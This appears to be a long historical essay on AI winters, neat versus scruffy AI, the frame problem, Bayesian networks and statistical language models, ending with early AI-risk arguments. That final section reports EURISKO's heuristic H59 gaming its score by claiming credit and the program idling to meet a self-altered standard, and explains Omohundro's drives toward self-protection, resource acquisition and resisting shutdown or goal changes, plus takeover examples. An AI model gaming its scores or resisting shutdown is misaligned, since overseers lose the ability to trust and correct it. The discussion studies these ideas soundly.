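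Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered. Their members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their experience shaped how the field remembers the decade. But accounts disagree about American funding. Phillips writes that DARPA's support for AI began to decline by the late 1970s, while Ohlander had heard that most of that support survived. Haigh's two sets of figures don't include yearly grant totals, which would help settle this.

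The case for a winter is much stronger in Britain, where the research council withdrew money from the main centre and the field took about ten years to recover. In the United States, the evidence suggests that conditions tightened at a few famous laboratories while the field around them grew. Writers who assume a worldwide first winter disagree about what caused it. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen blame the criticism of neural networks in *Perceptrons*, whereas Senator blames logic's failure to handle real problems.

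### Competing explanations

The most familiar explanation of AI winters is that researchers and companies promised too much. Haigh points out that people also made overoptimistic forecasts about computer graphics and databases, and that those fields eventually met them. Like expert systems, relational databases (which store information in linked tables) began as a bold idea of disputed practicality and were sold by start-ups with close ties to universities. Oracle, which sold relational databases, became one of the world's most successful companies. This history also counts against Phillips's view that the founders' academic background caused much of the damage. Big promises seem to have been harmful mainly when the product did not work well enough for its buyers.

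Many buyers had doubts from the start. In a 1986 study for the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, most financial services executives were "less than enthusiastic" about the future of expert systems, but a significant percentage thought they could not risk staying out. People who buy for fear of missing out can easily stop when competitors do, which may partly explain why John McDermott's patient customers were so rare.

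Technical limits are the obvious alternative. Expert systems were brittle and expensive to maintain, and no amount of modesty in the advertising would have changed that. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar try to make the idea precise by distinguishing three kinds of limit:

- A method may be unable to represent the solution, as a simple perceptron cannot represent exclusive-or.
- Finding the solution may take too much computing.
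- There may be too little data to be confident that the program will work on new cases.

They call an approach fragile if at least two of these limits apply at once, given realistic amounts of data and computing power. In their view, fragility is necessary but not sufficient for the kind of collapse seen in a winter.

This explanation does not fit the timing well. The combinatorial explosion was as real in 1983, when investors were enthusiastic, as in 1988. Some of the mathematics also concerns technology that few companies were buying. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar connect the second winter with the vanishing gradient, among other limits. This is the fading of the training signal as it passes back through the layers of a neural network. It helps to explain why neural networks did not quickly replace expert systems, but not why customers stopped buying expert systems.

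AI funding and publications rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, even though Korean programs had the same mathematical limits as programs elsewhere. This suggests that local funding decisions mattered a great deal, though South Korea may just have been catching up with other countries.

Hardware economics explains the fall of the Lisp machines very well, but little else. If expensive hardware had held expert systems back, cheap workstations should have made shells easier to sell. Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it would abandon Lisp for C, a language that ran well on ordinary computers, and it still lost most of a year's revenue in 1988. Phillips believes that the companies that switched earliest did better on the whole, so specialised hardware probably harmed the software business somewhat as well.

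Dependence on a few funders fits the American and British cuts of the 1960s and 1970s best, but it also mattered in the 1980s. DARPA's research money accounted for much of the AI market until the agency began cutting it. The company Inference had no strong ties to MIT, Stanford or Carnegie Mellon and found it hard to get DARPA contracts, so it turned to private customers such as American Express. Phillips thinks this helped it survive the cuts. But the roughly $30 million that Inference raised from venture capitalists may also have helped, and a single company is weak evidence.

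The computer scientist James Hendler argued in 2008 that AI winters come from several causes converging. The dates support him, since Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt and DARPA gave up its land vehicle both in 1987, while cheap workstations were replacing Lisp machines. The weakness of such an account is that it is hard to refute, because several things go wrong in almost any bad year.

### A model of boom and bust

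Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, show that a market can go through booms and busts without any technical failure. Their model of a single product follows three quantities:

- change in supply = b × investment − d × supply
- change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand ÷ u) − α × supply × demand
- change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

Here u is the size of the market, and b, c, d and r are fixed rates. The key parameter, α, determines how strongly sales attract new investment. When supply meets demand, sales bring in money, and the money creates more supply. This takes time, so supply can overshoot, using up demand faster than demand can recover. Sales then fall, and investment dries up. Supply shrinks, demand recovers, and the cycle begins again.

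With the values Roman and Bertolotti chose, the product disappears from the market if α is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and about 0.005 the market settles, and above 0.005 it swings up and down forever. In a larger version of the model, ten related technologies increase the size of one another's markets. Booms and busts then become irregular and start at lower levels of investment, and demand can eventually collapse permanently.

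The model shows that heavy investment alone could have caused a bust, but not that it did. Roman and Bertolotti chose its numbers to illustrate typical behaviour, and compared the results with trading in NFTs (digital certificates of ownership) rather than with sales of expert systems. In the one-product version, demand recovers without the product improving. But demand for Lisp machines never recovered, and the AI that attracted investors in the 2010s used neural networks.

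Different causes best explain different parts of the collapse. Cheap workstations ruined the makers of Lisp machines, while the labour of building and maintaining expert systems limited the market for shells. DARPA's cuts then hurt companies and laboratories that had few other sources of money. Overpromising was probably the main reason these separate failures became a winter, because so many different products had been sold as "AI" that each failure damaged the reputation of the others.

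### Expert systems and language models

In a paper for the AAAI's 2026 conference, Senator compared the expert systems boom with the boom in language models. He puts investment at about $1 billion in 1985 and more than $252 billion in 2024. These figures probably don't count the same things, but even after adjusting for inflation, the second is more than eighty times the first. Eight papers at the AAAI's 1980 conference had "expert" in their titles. The number with "large language model" or "LLM" in their titles rose from two at the 2023 conference to 264 at the 2025 conference.

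Many trials failed in both booms. Phillips found that companies used very few of the expert systems they built in the 1980s, and Senator cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. But he also reports that 78% of organisations now use AI for at least one function. The leading supplier of specialised hardware is in a far stronger position than Symbolics was. Symbolics sold few machines, mostly to research laboratories, and could not keep up with bigger rivals. Nvidia, which supplies most of today's specialised chips, is one of the most valuable companies in the world.

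The largest difference is in what the programs can do. An expert system covered one narrow subject, whereas a single language model can answer questions about medicine, write software and, as the 3SUM result showed, make important discoveries in mathematics. Developers no longer have to enter knowledge by hand, a task that did much to limit the market for shells. A model can still cost more to build and run than its customers will pay.

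Senator describes three ways a boom can end. People can become disillusioned, which brings a winter, as happened with expert systems. They can become more realistic, so that the boom deflates slowly while they learn what the technology is good for. Or the technology can meet or exceed expectations and transform the world, which Senator calls an explosion. His example is the internet. Internet shares crashed in 2000, so a crash in share prices would not by itself show which of the three was happening.

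## Neats and scruffies, and the move from logic to probability

During the expert systems boom and the winter that followed, AI researchers also disagreed about what should count as a result. "Neats" looked for formal theories with provable properties, while "scruffies" looked for programs that behaved well, however untidy they were inside. By the mid-1990s much of the field had moved from logic to probability, and researchers increasingly judged their work by scores on shared tests.

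### Two ideas of a result

Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale, put the terms "neat" and "scruffy" into print in 1981 and credited them to "an unnamed but easily guessable colleague". In *EP 4.4*, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) identifies the colleague as Roger Schank. According to *Pluralizing Logics*, neats wanted their systems to be sound and complete. A sound system never derives a false conclusion from true premises, and a complete one can derive everything that follows from them. Scruffies wanted their systems to work, even if that meant representing knowledge messily.

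McCarthy, the leading neat, hoped to reduce intelligent action to axioms. Nils Nilsson, who held similar views, told the AAAI in 1983 that the field needed both neat and scruffy approaches, but that programs should store much of their knowledge in a form like logic. Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that rephrased newspaper reports and made up stories. These programs relied on scripts, which list the usual events in a familiar situation. If a story mentions only that Ann ordered soup and left a tip, a restaurant script lets a program infer that she ate the soup.

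Minsky sided with the scruffies but wanted to combine the two approaches. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, blamed the rigidity of symbolic programs on an "excessive concern with logical consistency and provability". He thought researchers were wrongly imitating physics, which explains a great deal with a few laws. Evolution had produced a brain with many specialised parts, so he expected a machine to need several kinds of representation, each making up for the weaknesses of the others.

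The weakness of scruffy work was that a program's good performance did not show which part of it was responsible. In the 1960s Abelson built an "ideology machine" that responded to political statements as the conservative senator Barry Goldwater might. He presented it as a general model of ideology that could run with different beliefs. But Wardrip-Fruin points out that the program's procedures were partisan too. They searched for ways to deny any good act by the "bad actors" and to excuse any bad act by the good ones, so loading a liberal's beliefs would not have made the program respond as a liberal would. By 1973 Abelson described it more modestly, as a model of a "true believer".

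The labels fit some people and projects badly. In a newsgroup discussion, *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996), the philosopher Aaron Sloman recalled that Stanford was mostly neat and MIT mostly scruffy. But Schank had come from Stanford, and David Marr at MIT tried to find a neat theory of vision. Cyc was both neat, with its assertions in formal logic, and scruffy, with its many special-purpose modules. Poirier (2025), in *Neat Versus Scruffy*, argues that researchers also used the labels to claim authority for some approaches over others, which is a good reason not to treat the labels as neutral.

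### The frame problem

The neats' central difficulty was describing change. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program to choose its actions by inferring in a formal language that they would achieve its goal. Such a program needs axioms about what each action does.

Suppose Ann walks Rex to the park. One axiom is enough to derive that Rex is now at the park. But it doesn't follow that he is still a dog, that Ann still owns him, or that her front door is still green, because deductive logic doesn't assume that facts stay the same unless a change is stated. Somebody has to add a "frame axiom" for each fact that the walk doesn't change. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact, there are 100,000 combinations, and nearly all of them need a frame axiom. The frame problem is how to avoid writing all these axioms.

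Programmers had a practical way around the frame problem. The planner STRIPS kept a list of current facts and changed only those mentioned in an action's description. This worked for many planning problems, but it left the assumption that nothing else changes implicit in the program's procedures. The neats wanted to state the assumption in logic, so that a program could reason about it and allow for exceptions.

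Ordinary logic cannot express such an assumption, because adding an axiom never removes a conclusion. In everyday reasoning, new information can remove one. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of a student who usually meets his adviser on Thursdays. He expects to do so next Thursday, but no longer expects to if he learns that the adviser will be out of town.

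In 1980 McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, and Drew McDermott with Jon Doyle published three logics for this kind of reasoning. All three allow default rules, which support a conclusion unless other known facts contradict it. McCarthy's method, circumscription, assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the axioms require it. A single default could then replace the frame axioms by stating that a fact true before an event remains true afterwards, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event.

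### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and McDermott, who were both at Yale, tested this default on a tiny story. A person is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots the person. The axioms are:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting makes the person dead, so being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
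4. Facts persist through events unless they are abnormal with respect to them.

No axiom connects waiting with the gun, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. But a second history also satisfies the axioms.

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended history | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | Life ends with the shot |
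| Unintended history | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | The gun becomes unloaded during the wait |

The second history is absurd, but it is no more abnormal than the first. It can be reached by working backwards from the person surviving the shot, which would be normal. The gun then cannot have been loaded when it was fired, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. Circumscription permits only conclusions that hold in every history with a minimal set of abnormalities, so it cannot settle whether the person is alive or dead after the shot. Hanks and McDermott got the same result with the other two logics.

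A weak conclusion is sometimes correct. If Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, the defaults should leave open whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. The shooting story caused more concern because everybody agrees on the answer and the axioms were the ones any user of these logics would naturally have written.

Two solutions soon appeared. Yoav Shoham at Yale devised a logic that puts abnormalities as late as possible, and Vladimir Lifschitz at Stanford extended circumscription so that its user could specify such an order. Both rule out the gun unloading itself, because that abnormality would come before the shot. Hanks and McDermott objected that the preference for late changes was now the real theory of reasoning and the logic only restated it. The preference can also give wrong answers. In Henry Kautz's example, somebody parks a car in the morning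 and finds it missing in the evening. If changes happen as late as possible, a thief must have taken it just before the owner came back.

### McDermott's critique of logic

McDermott went further in "A Critique of Pure Reason", which circulated in 1986 and appeared the following year with replies from other researchers. He had been a prominent supporter of logic, as Reichgelt (1987) notes in a review. The logicists planned to write down what people know as axioms before deciding how programs would use it. McDermott argued that this made sense only if much of thinking was deduction, and that most thinking was not. For example, somebody who sees an empty soda cup and works out how it got there is guessing at a cause, and somebody who makes a plan can rarely prove that it will work. He considered several defences of the logicist programme, including default rules, and rejected them.

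McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, called this a recantation but was not discouraged. He answered at greater length in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that explaining the soda cup takes more than deduction, but thought deduction was essential. Similarly, he thought a planner does something very like proving that a plan works, though only within a simplified model. His group had already produced two formalisms that solved the shooting problem, and he bet that anyone who invented another way to express common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

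Others gave logic a smaller role. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought logic was suited to showing that a line of reasoning is sound, but not to finding it. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott. He pointed out that endless conclusions follow from any set of beliefs and nearly all of them are useless, so a reasoner has to choose which ones to draw, based on its goals and what it expects to gain.

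McCarthy was right that the shooting problem would not stop the logicists, who went on to find better treatments of the frame problem. But the shooting problem supports McDermott's main doubt, which was whether they could write down common sense first and worry about reasoning later. Researchers had used these logics for six years before anyone found that they gave the wrong result on a story with three events. Logicists could hardly put off studying reasoning if they could not predict what would follow from four axioms.

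### Evidence counted twice

Expert systems already handled uncertainty with numbers, but MYCIN's certainty factors had the basic flaw of counting repeated evidence as new. Suppose a licence inspector wants to know whether a household has a dog. The postman says it does, and so does a neighbour, each with a certainty of 0.6. MYCIN would combine their reports into a certainty of 0.84, even if the neighbour were only repeating what the postman told her. It would do the same with two copies of one rule. If ten people repeated the postman's report, the certainty would rise above 0.999.

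No change to the formula can correct this, because it takes only the two numbers as input, and whether the reports are independent depends on where they came from. The supposed strength of expert systems was that people could add each rule without considering the others. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that this independence between rules was the problem. He gave the example of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, when several news outlets could repeat one casualty report.

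Pearl also showed that chaining sensible rules can lead to a wrong conclusion. One rule might be that if the grass is wet, it has probably rained (0.7), and another that if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet (0.9). If the sprinkler was on, a program that chains these rules concludes with a certainty of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 that it has rained. But the sprinkler explains the wet grass, which makes rain less likely.

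Peter Cheeseman argued in "In Defense of Probability" (1985) that AI needed only probability theory to reason under uncertainty. Many researchers had rejected it because they thought of a probability as a frequency, which a unique event does not have. Cheeseman treated probability as a degree of belief given the evidence. On this view, default rules also become simpler, because new evidence can raise or lower a probability without a special logic for withdrawing conclusions.

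MYCIN's designers had a better reason to avoid probability. It seemed to require too many numbers. With n yes-or-no questions there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers, and a full description needs a probability for all but one of them, since the probabilities add up to 1.

### A network with three nodes

Pearl's answer was the Bayesian network, which he set out in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). Each node in the network stands for a question, and arrows lead to it from the nodes it directly depends on. The inspector's problem has three nodes in a row:

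household has a dog → postman reports a dog → neighbour reports a dog

The missing arrow matters most. Nothing leads directly from the dog to the neighbour, because she knows only what the postman tells her. The network needs five numbers, all invented for this example:

- 25% of households have a dog.
- The postman reports a dog at 90% of households that have one, and at 10% of those that don't.
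- The neighbour reports a dog in 80% of cases in which the postman did, and in 5% of cases in which he did not.

Without the network's structure, three questions would need 2³ − 1 = 7 numbers, and thirty would need more than a billion. If each of the thirty depends directly on at most three others, 30 × 2³ = 240 numbers are enough.

Among 400 households, 100 would have a dog, and the postman would report 90 of them. He would also wrongly report a dog at 30 of the other 300. Of his 120 reports, 90 would be correct, so his report raises the probability that a household has a dog from 25% to 75%.

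The neighbour then repeats 80% of his reports, true or false. She therefore repeats 72 reports about households with a dog and 24 about households without one. The probability of a dog is still 72 out of 96, or 75%, so her report rightly adds nothing. If she had looked for herself and was as reliable as the postman, she would have confirmed 81 of his 90 correct reports and only 3 of his 30 mistakes. The probability would then be 81 out of 84, or about 96%. The two cases have different networks, so a program can treat them differently.

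The same approach gives a sensible answer to the shooting problem. If a gun has a 0.99 probability of staying loaded during a wait, and a shot from a loaded gun has a 0.95 probability of killing, the person dies with a probability of about 0.94. The history in which the gun unloads itself remains possible but no longer counts equally with the intended one. The frame problem remains, because somebody still has to decide which facts each event can affect.

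Bayesian networks did not end the combinatorial explosion either. Updating the probabilities is fast if the links form no loops, even when the direction of the arrows is ignored. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that updating is NP-hard in general, so large networks often needed approximations.

The idea still spread quickly. Stuart Russell, whom Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, compared Pearl's contribution to George Boole's to logic. He recalled that leading researchers from both the logical and neural-network camps took up probability within a few years. Pearl received the Turing Award in 2011.

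### Counting words

A parallel change in language research began outside AI. In the 1970s IBM wanted new uses for its mainframes, and a group under Fred Jelinek worked on turning speech into text. Symbolic researchers expected such a program to need knowledge of the world. To parse "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", for example, it would need to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not.

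Jelinek's group estimated probabilities from text instead. For each possible sequence of words, the program multiplied the probability that the words would produce the recorded sounds by the probability that they would occur in English. It then chose the sequence with the highest product. "Tail" and "tale" sound the same, so the first probability is the same for both. But if "dog's" appears 1,000 times in a collection of text, followed by "tail" 50 times and by "tale" once, the second probability favours "tail" by 50 to 1, even though the program contains no facts about dogs.

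This required a great deal of text, because a vocabulary of 5,000 words has 25 million possible pairs and 125 billion possible sequences of three. IBM's largest collection came from its own legal department, which had digitized 100 million words of documents while fighting antitrust cases. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. By 1984 it could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process one sentence.

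In the late 1980s the group applied similar methods to translation, and by about 1992 statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in mainstream parsing research. The linguist Yorick Wilks called the approach "big data, small program".

Shared tests helped the probabilistic approach win. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) describes an implicit bargain after the Second World War, in which American scientists provided useful technology and advice and in return chose their own goals and ways of evaluating their work. From the late 1980s DARPA took over part of the evaluation in speech research. The groups it funded ran their programs on the same new recordings, and a federal standards agency scored the results. The usual measure was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. A program that gets one word wrong and drops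 another in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 20%.

Researchers could not prepare for unseen recordings the way Winograd had prepared SHRDLU's dialogue, and a sceptical official could follow the scores from year to year. Communications of the ACM describes speech recognition as one of the parts of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme that were progressing well. But a shared score also encourages everybody to work on whatever it measures, which here was transcription, not understanding.

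### What the numbers no longer stated

MYCIN could show a doctor the rules behind its advice, and Pearl wanted to keep this advantage. In his networks, experts would choose the nodes and arrows, so a program could justify a conclusion by pointing to the links that led to it.

In Jelinek's model, by contrast, the figure of 50 in 1,000 for "tail" after "dog's" reflects a mixture of facts about animals, English grammar and the kinds of documents in the collection. If the figure is wrong, there is no false belief to find and correct. Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale, because their weights are not known to correspond one-to-one with pieces of knowledge. Pearl later dismissed such methods as "just fitting a curve to data". He was right about how they are trained, but he underestimated how much a fitted curve could eventually do.

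### Did the neats win?

In 2003 Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook described the turn to mathematical methods as a victory of the neats. It was, in the sense that probability has axioms and theorems, and a researcher can prove that an updating method is correct. But McCarthy's kind of neat had lost, because the winning theory was not logic and researchers increasingly estimated its probabilities from data. The speech researchers also had their own standard, and would accept a crude model of English if it lowered the error rate.

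Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, made the neats' victory look more doubtful. Its training methods are neat in that they use calculus to work out how a small change in each weight affects the error. But developers choose the number of layers, the training data and many other settings largely by experiment, and theory seldom predicts which choice will work best. By 2021 Russell and Norvig saw this as a return to scruffy methods. Sloman had already written in 1996 that neural networks had neat mathematics behind them but behaved in ways that were "pretty scruffy and hard to understand".

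Sloman thought some scruffiness was unavoidable because any machine that acts in a changing world will store mistakes and draw further conclusions from them, and it cannot feasibly check everything it has stored for consistency. His argument concerns a system's internal workings, so neat methods can still be applied from outside. AlphaProof, for example, pairs a trained network with a strict proof checker.

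## Explicit goals and planners in early ideas of AI risk

The neats' formal methods also gave AI an exact definition of a goal. In a symbolic planner, a goal is a formula that a person writes, and the program searches for actions that will make it true. Several early arguments about the dangers of AI imagine a far more capable machine that works in much the same way. These arguments may not apply to today's most capable systems, because those are trained networks and nobody writes a goal formula into their weights.

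### What a planner leaves out

The planner STRIPS came from the laboratory that built the robot Shakey. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, describe its task as turning a starting description of the world into one from which a theorem prover can derive the goal. The description is a list of logical formulas, such as "the robot is at a". Each action has three parts:

- preconditions, which must hold before the robot can act;
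- an add list of formulas that become true;
- a delete list of formulas that may no longer be true.

STRIPS avoids the frame problem by assuming that an action changes only what its description lists. It chooses actions by means-ends analysis, as GPS did.

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), an earlier technical note, works through a small problem in which a robot starts at place a, object B at b and object C at c. The goal is that B is at k and C is not at c. The plan is to go to c, push C to b, and then push B to k. The goal doesn't specify where C should end up, so the planner fills in b, where the robot has to go anyway to push B. But B is still at b when C arrives. The formulas rule out an object being in two places at once but not two objects being in the same place, so a real robot following the plan might have pushed one object into the other.

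The same kind of omission can do damage in a house. Suppose a robot in the study has to fetch coffee from the kitchen. It can go straight there through the hall, or take a longer way through the dining room. The goal is "coffee in the study", and the robot has three kinds of action:

| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from x to y | Robot in x; a way leads from x to y | Robot in x | Robot in y |
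| Pick up the coffee in x | Robot in x; coffee in x | Coffee in x | Robot holds coffee |
| Put down the coffee in x | Robot in x; robot holds coffee | Robot holds coffee | Coffee in x |

Going through the hall takes four actions: go to the kitchen, pick up the coffee, go back and put it down. Going through the dining room adds one action each way, for a total of six. A planner that searches for the shortest plan (which STRIPS was not guaranteed to find) therefore sends the robot through the hall, where it knocks over a vase. The vase does not appear in any formula, so the planner could not have predicted this.

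Giving the planner more knowledge would not have saved the vase. Suppose a programmer adds "the vase is whole" to the starting facts and to the delete list for going through the hall. The planner can now derive that the vase will break, but it returns the same four actions because the coffee still ends up in the study. The plan changes only if somebody adds "the vase is whole" to the goal. But the dining room may contain something else that breaks, and the list of things to protect has no obvious end. The programmer cannot simply add "and nothing else changes" either, because the coffee has to leave the kitchen.

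When two plans both reach the goal, facts that the goal leaves out don't affect a planner's choice between them. In 1976 McCarthy suggested a safeguard that does not require a complete goal. He wanted obedient programs that would tell the user all the consequences of every action they were considering. This would work for a robot that can predict that its plan will break a vase, but not for one that has no formula about the vase breaking.

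### EURISKO and the rule that took credit

Lenat's program EURISKO, which he worked on before Cyc, had no single goal formula. It gave each concept a worth between 0 and 1,000 and spent more effort on those that had proved useful. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains that the program stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so one heuristic could examine and rewrite another.

In one case, EURISKO generalised a successful heuristic, H12, by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version passed the first, quick test of relevance more often, but was not useful more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of those it kept was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

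EURISKO became famous for winning the 1981 American championship of Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Designing a ship involves about 50 choices with roughly ten options each, so there are some 10⁵⁰ possible designs. EURISKO simulated battles between fleets, looked for what had distinguished the winner and turned it into design rules. Most players at the championship brought about 20 large, agile ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical exchange of fire it lost 15 ships and destroyed five, which left it with 81 ships against its opponent's 15.

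Some of EURISKO's advantages came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on a crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat wrote that EURISKO had found flaws in the rules rather than principles of naval design. He added that its lack of common sense had helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like.

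The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

Lenat checked EURISKO's work about every twelve hours of running time, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win. A less extreme fleet of the same kind came second in 1981, so a human player had found part of the same solution.

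An episode inside the program was more important for later arguments. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, and at first Lenat could not tell why. Whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could modify all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. Lenat finally set aside a small part of the code that they could not change.

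Johnson wrote that the heuristic H59 "in effect, had learned how to cheat", but H59 didn't need a concept of cheating to do this. EURISKO produced many heuristics and favoured those with a high worth, and a heuristic could gain worth by claiming credit. Lenat also recalled nights when EURISKO changed its own rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then met this standard by doing nothing until morning.

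Yudkowsky later used EURISKO mainly as an example of self-improvement, and wrote that it "may still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that an AI able to improve itself might rapidly become far more capable than people. To explain why EURISKO had not, he said that it could rewrite its heuristics but lacked the insight to find much better ones. When the forum discussion *Let's reimplement Eurisko* raised the idea of rebuilding the program, Yudkowsky replied that he was glad Lenat had not published the code.

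EURISKO is weak evidence that a program can improve itself without limit. Lenat had to enter 146 concepts by hand for Traveller alone, and this dependence is described on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, as the program's great limitation. EURISKO is better evidence that a program that keeps whatever scores well may keep methods that score in ways nobody wanted.

### From Minsky's genie to the rational agent

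Minsky (1984), in an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, expected people to stop writing procedures and simply tell computers what they wanted done. Large programs would then work out how to do it. This is a planner's division of labour, in which a person supplies the goal and the machine supplies the means. Minsky added three dangers:

- The more methods people allow a machine to use, the more ways it has to misinterpret their goals, perhaps without their noticing until it is too late.
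- People don't have clear, consistent wishes to state. Minsky thought that anyone with three wishes would be tempted to use the first to ask the genie what they wanted most.
- People will be tempted to build goal-achieving programs that make themselves more powerful. It would then take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for the machines to put their own goals first.

The first danger is much older than AI, as Minsky acknowledged by citing the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In a timeline of ideas about AI risk, Muehlhauser (2012) lists Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots ordered to protect people from harm take over every part of human life. Planners provided a mechanism for the danger in these stories, because a program takes its goal literally.

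Writers also credit Minsky with a more extreme example. In the version in Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, a machine with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis takes over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The example is not in the epilogue, and Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it "possibly" comes from him. As with the coffee robot, the harm is a side effect of how the machine pursues its goal, but this machine can use everything on the planet.

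Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook replaced the planner with a broader idea, the intelligent agent, which Communications of the ACM describes as the book's unifying theme. The simplest agents, such as thermostats, only react. Agents in the most advanced of the book's four classes choose actions using a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. For each action, such an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

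Suppose the coffee is worth 10, each action costs 1, and going through the hall has a 30% chance of breaking the vase. If the utility function ignores the vase, the hall scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the dining room 10 − 6 = 4, so the agent takes the hall. If a broken vase costs 20, the hall scores 6 − 0.3 × 20 = 0, so the agent goes through the dining room. Utilities allow for risk and trade-offs, which a STRIPS goal does not. But like the planner, the agent is indifferent to anything left out of its objective, because omitting the vase has the same effect as giving it a value of zero. The agent may also have no stopping point. STRIPS stops when its formula is true, whereas an agent that gains utility from every cup of coffee can always gain more by fetching another.

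Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that such agents, even with very different goals, would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep others from changing their goals. These tendencies could arise from planning. In STRIPS, for example, a missing precondition becomes a new goal. Almost every action requires the robot to be switched on, but STRIPS can ignore this because nothing in its world changes except through the robot's own actions. A more capable agent could predict that somebody might switch it off and plan to prevent it. On this view, even a harmless goal such as winning at chess can be dangerous. Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that designers could counteract, so his argument does not show that every capable agent will act on them.

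Russell refined the approach that his textbook had helped to spread, and later criticised it. *Defining Intelligence* describes his "bounded optimal" program, the best possible one for a machine that can do only so much computing before the world changes. This makes the agent more realistic but still gives it a fixed objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell called the practice of giving machines fixed objectives the "standard model" of AI and argued that people should abandon it, because they cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. He also warned that an optimiser may push whatever its objective omits to extremes. For example, if a robot's score counts only delivery time, it will drive at full speed regardless of noise or danger.

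Russell proposed that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first gives the owner a chance to switch it off, and the owner does so only when the action would be bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot has a reason not to disable the switch. That reason disappears if the robot is certain that the action is good, and weakens if the owner often makes mistakes.

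### Does the picture fit trained networks?

Critics object that a trained network has no place where anybody writes a goal. Developers choose the score used in training, but training only adjusts the weights, and the finished network need not contain a formula for that score. The researcher Ben Garfinkel made a related point in an interview (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). In the classic arguments, a highly capable machine receives its goal separately, whereas training shapes a system's abilities and tendencies at the same time. Long before a household robot became very capable, its developers would probably notice that it kept breaking vases.

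In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system that took commands too literally would fail in minor jobs, so nobody would trust it with important ones. This is a strong objection to the story of a machine that wrecks the world through a misunderstanding, since language models can predict that people value their vases. But that doesn't ensure that a system will act on what people want, just as the second coffee robot's prediction that the vase would break didn't ensure that it would protect the vase.

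Defenders reply that the arguments depend only on goal-directed behaviour, however it comes about. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that developers grow today's systems instead of writing them line by line. They think this makes the problem worse, because nobody can inspect or set the resulting goals. The concern also has roots outside symbolic AI. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, who had learning machines in mind, warned people to make sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted.

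EURISKO resembles trained networks more closely than STRIPS does. Its heuristic H59 survived because it scored well, although nobody had given it the goal of collecting credit. Training similarly strengthens whatever behaviour the score rewards. The comparison supports the worry that systems will exploit their scores, but it does not show that they will form lasting goals of their own, which Omohundro's argument requires.

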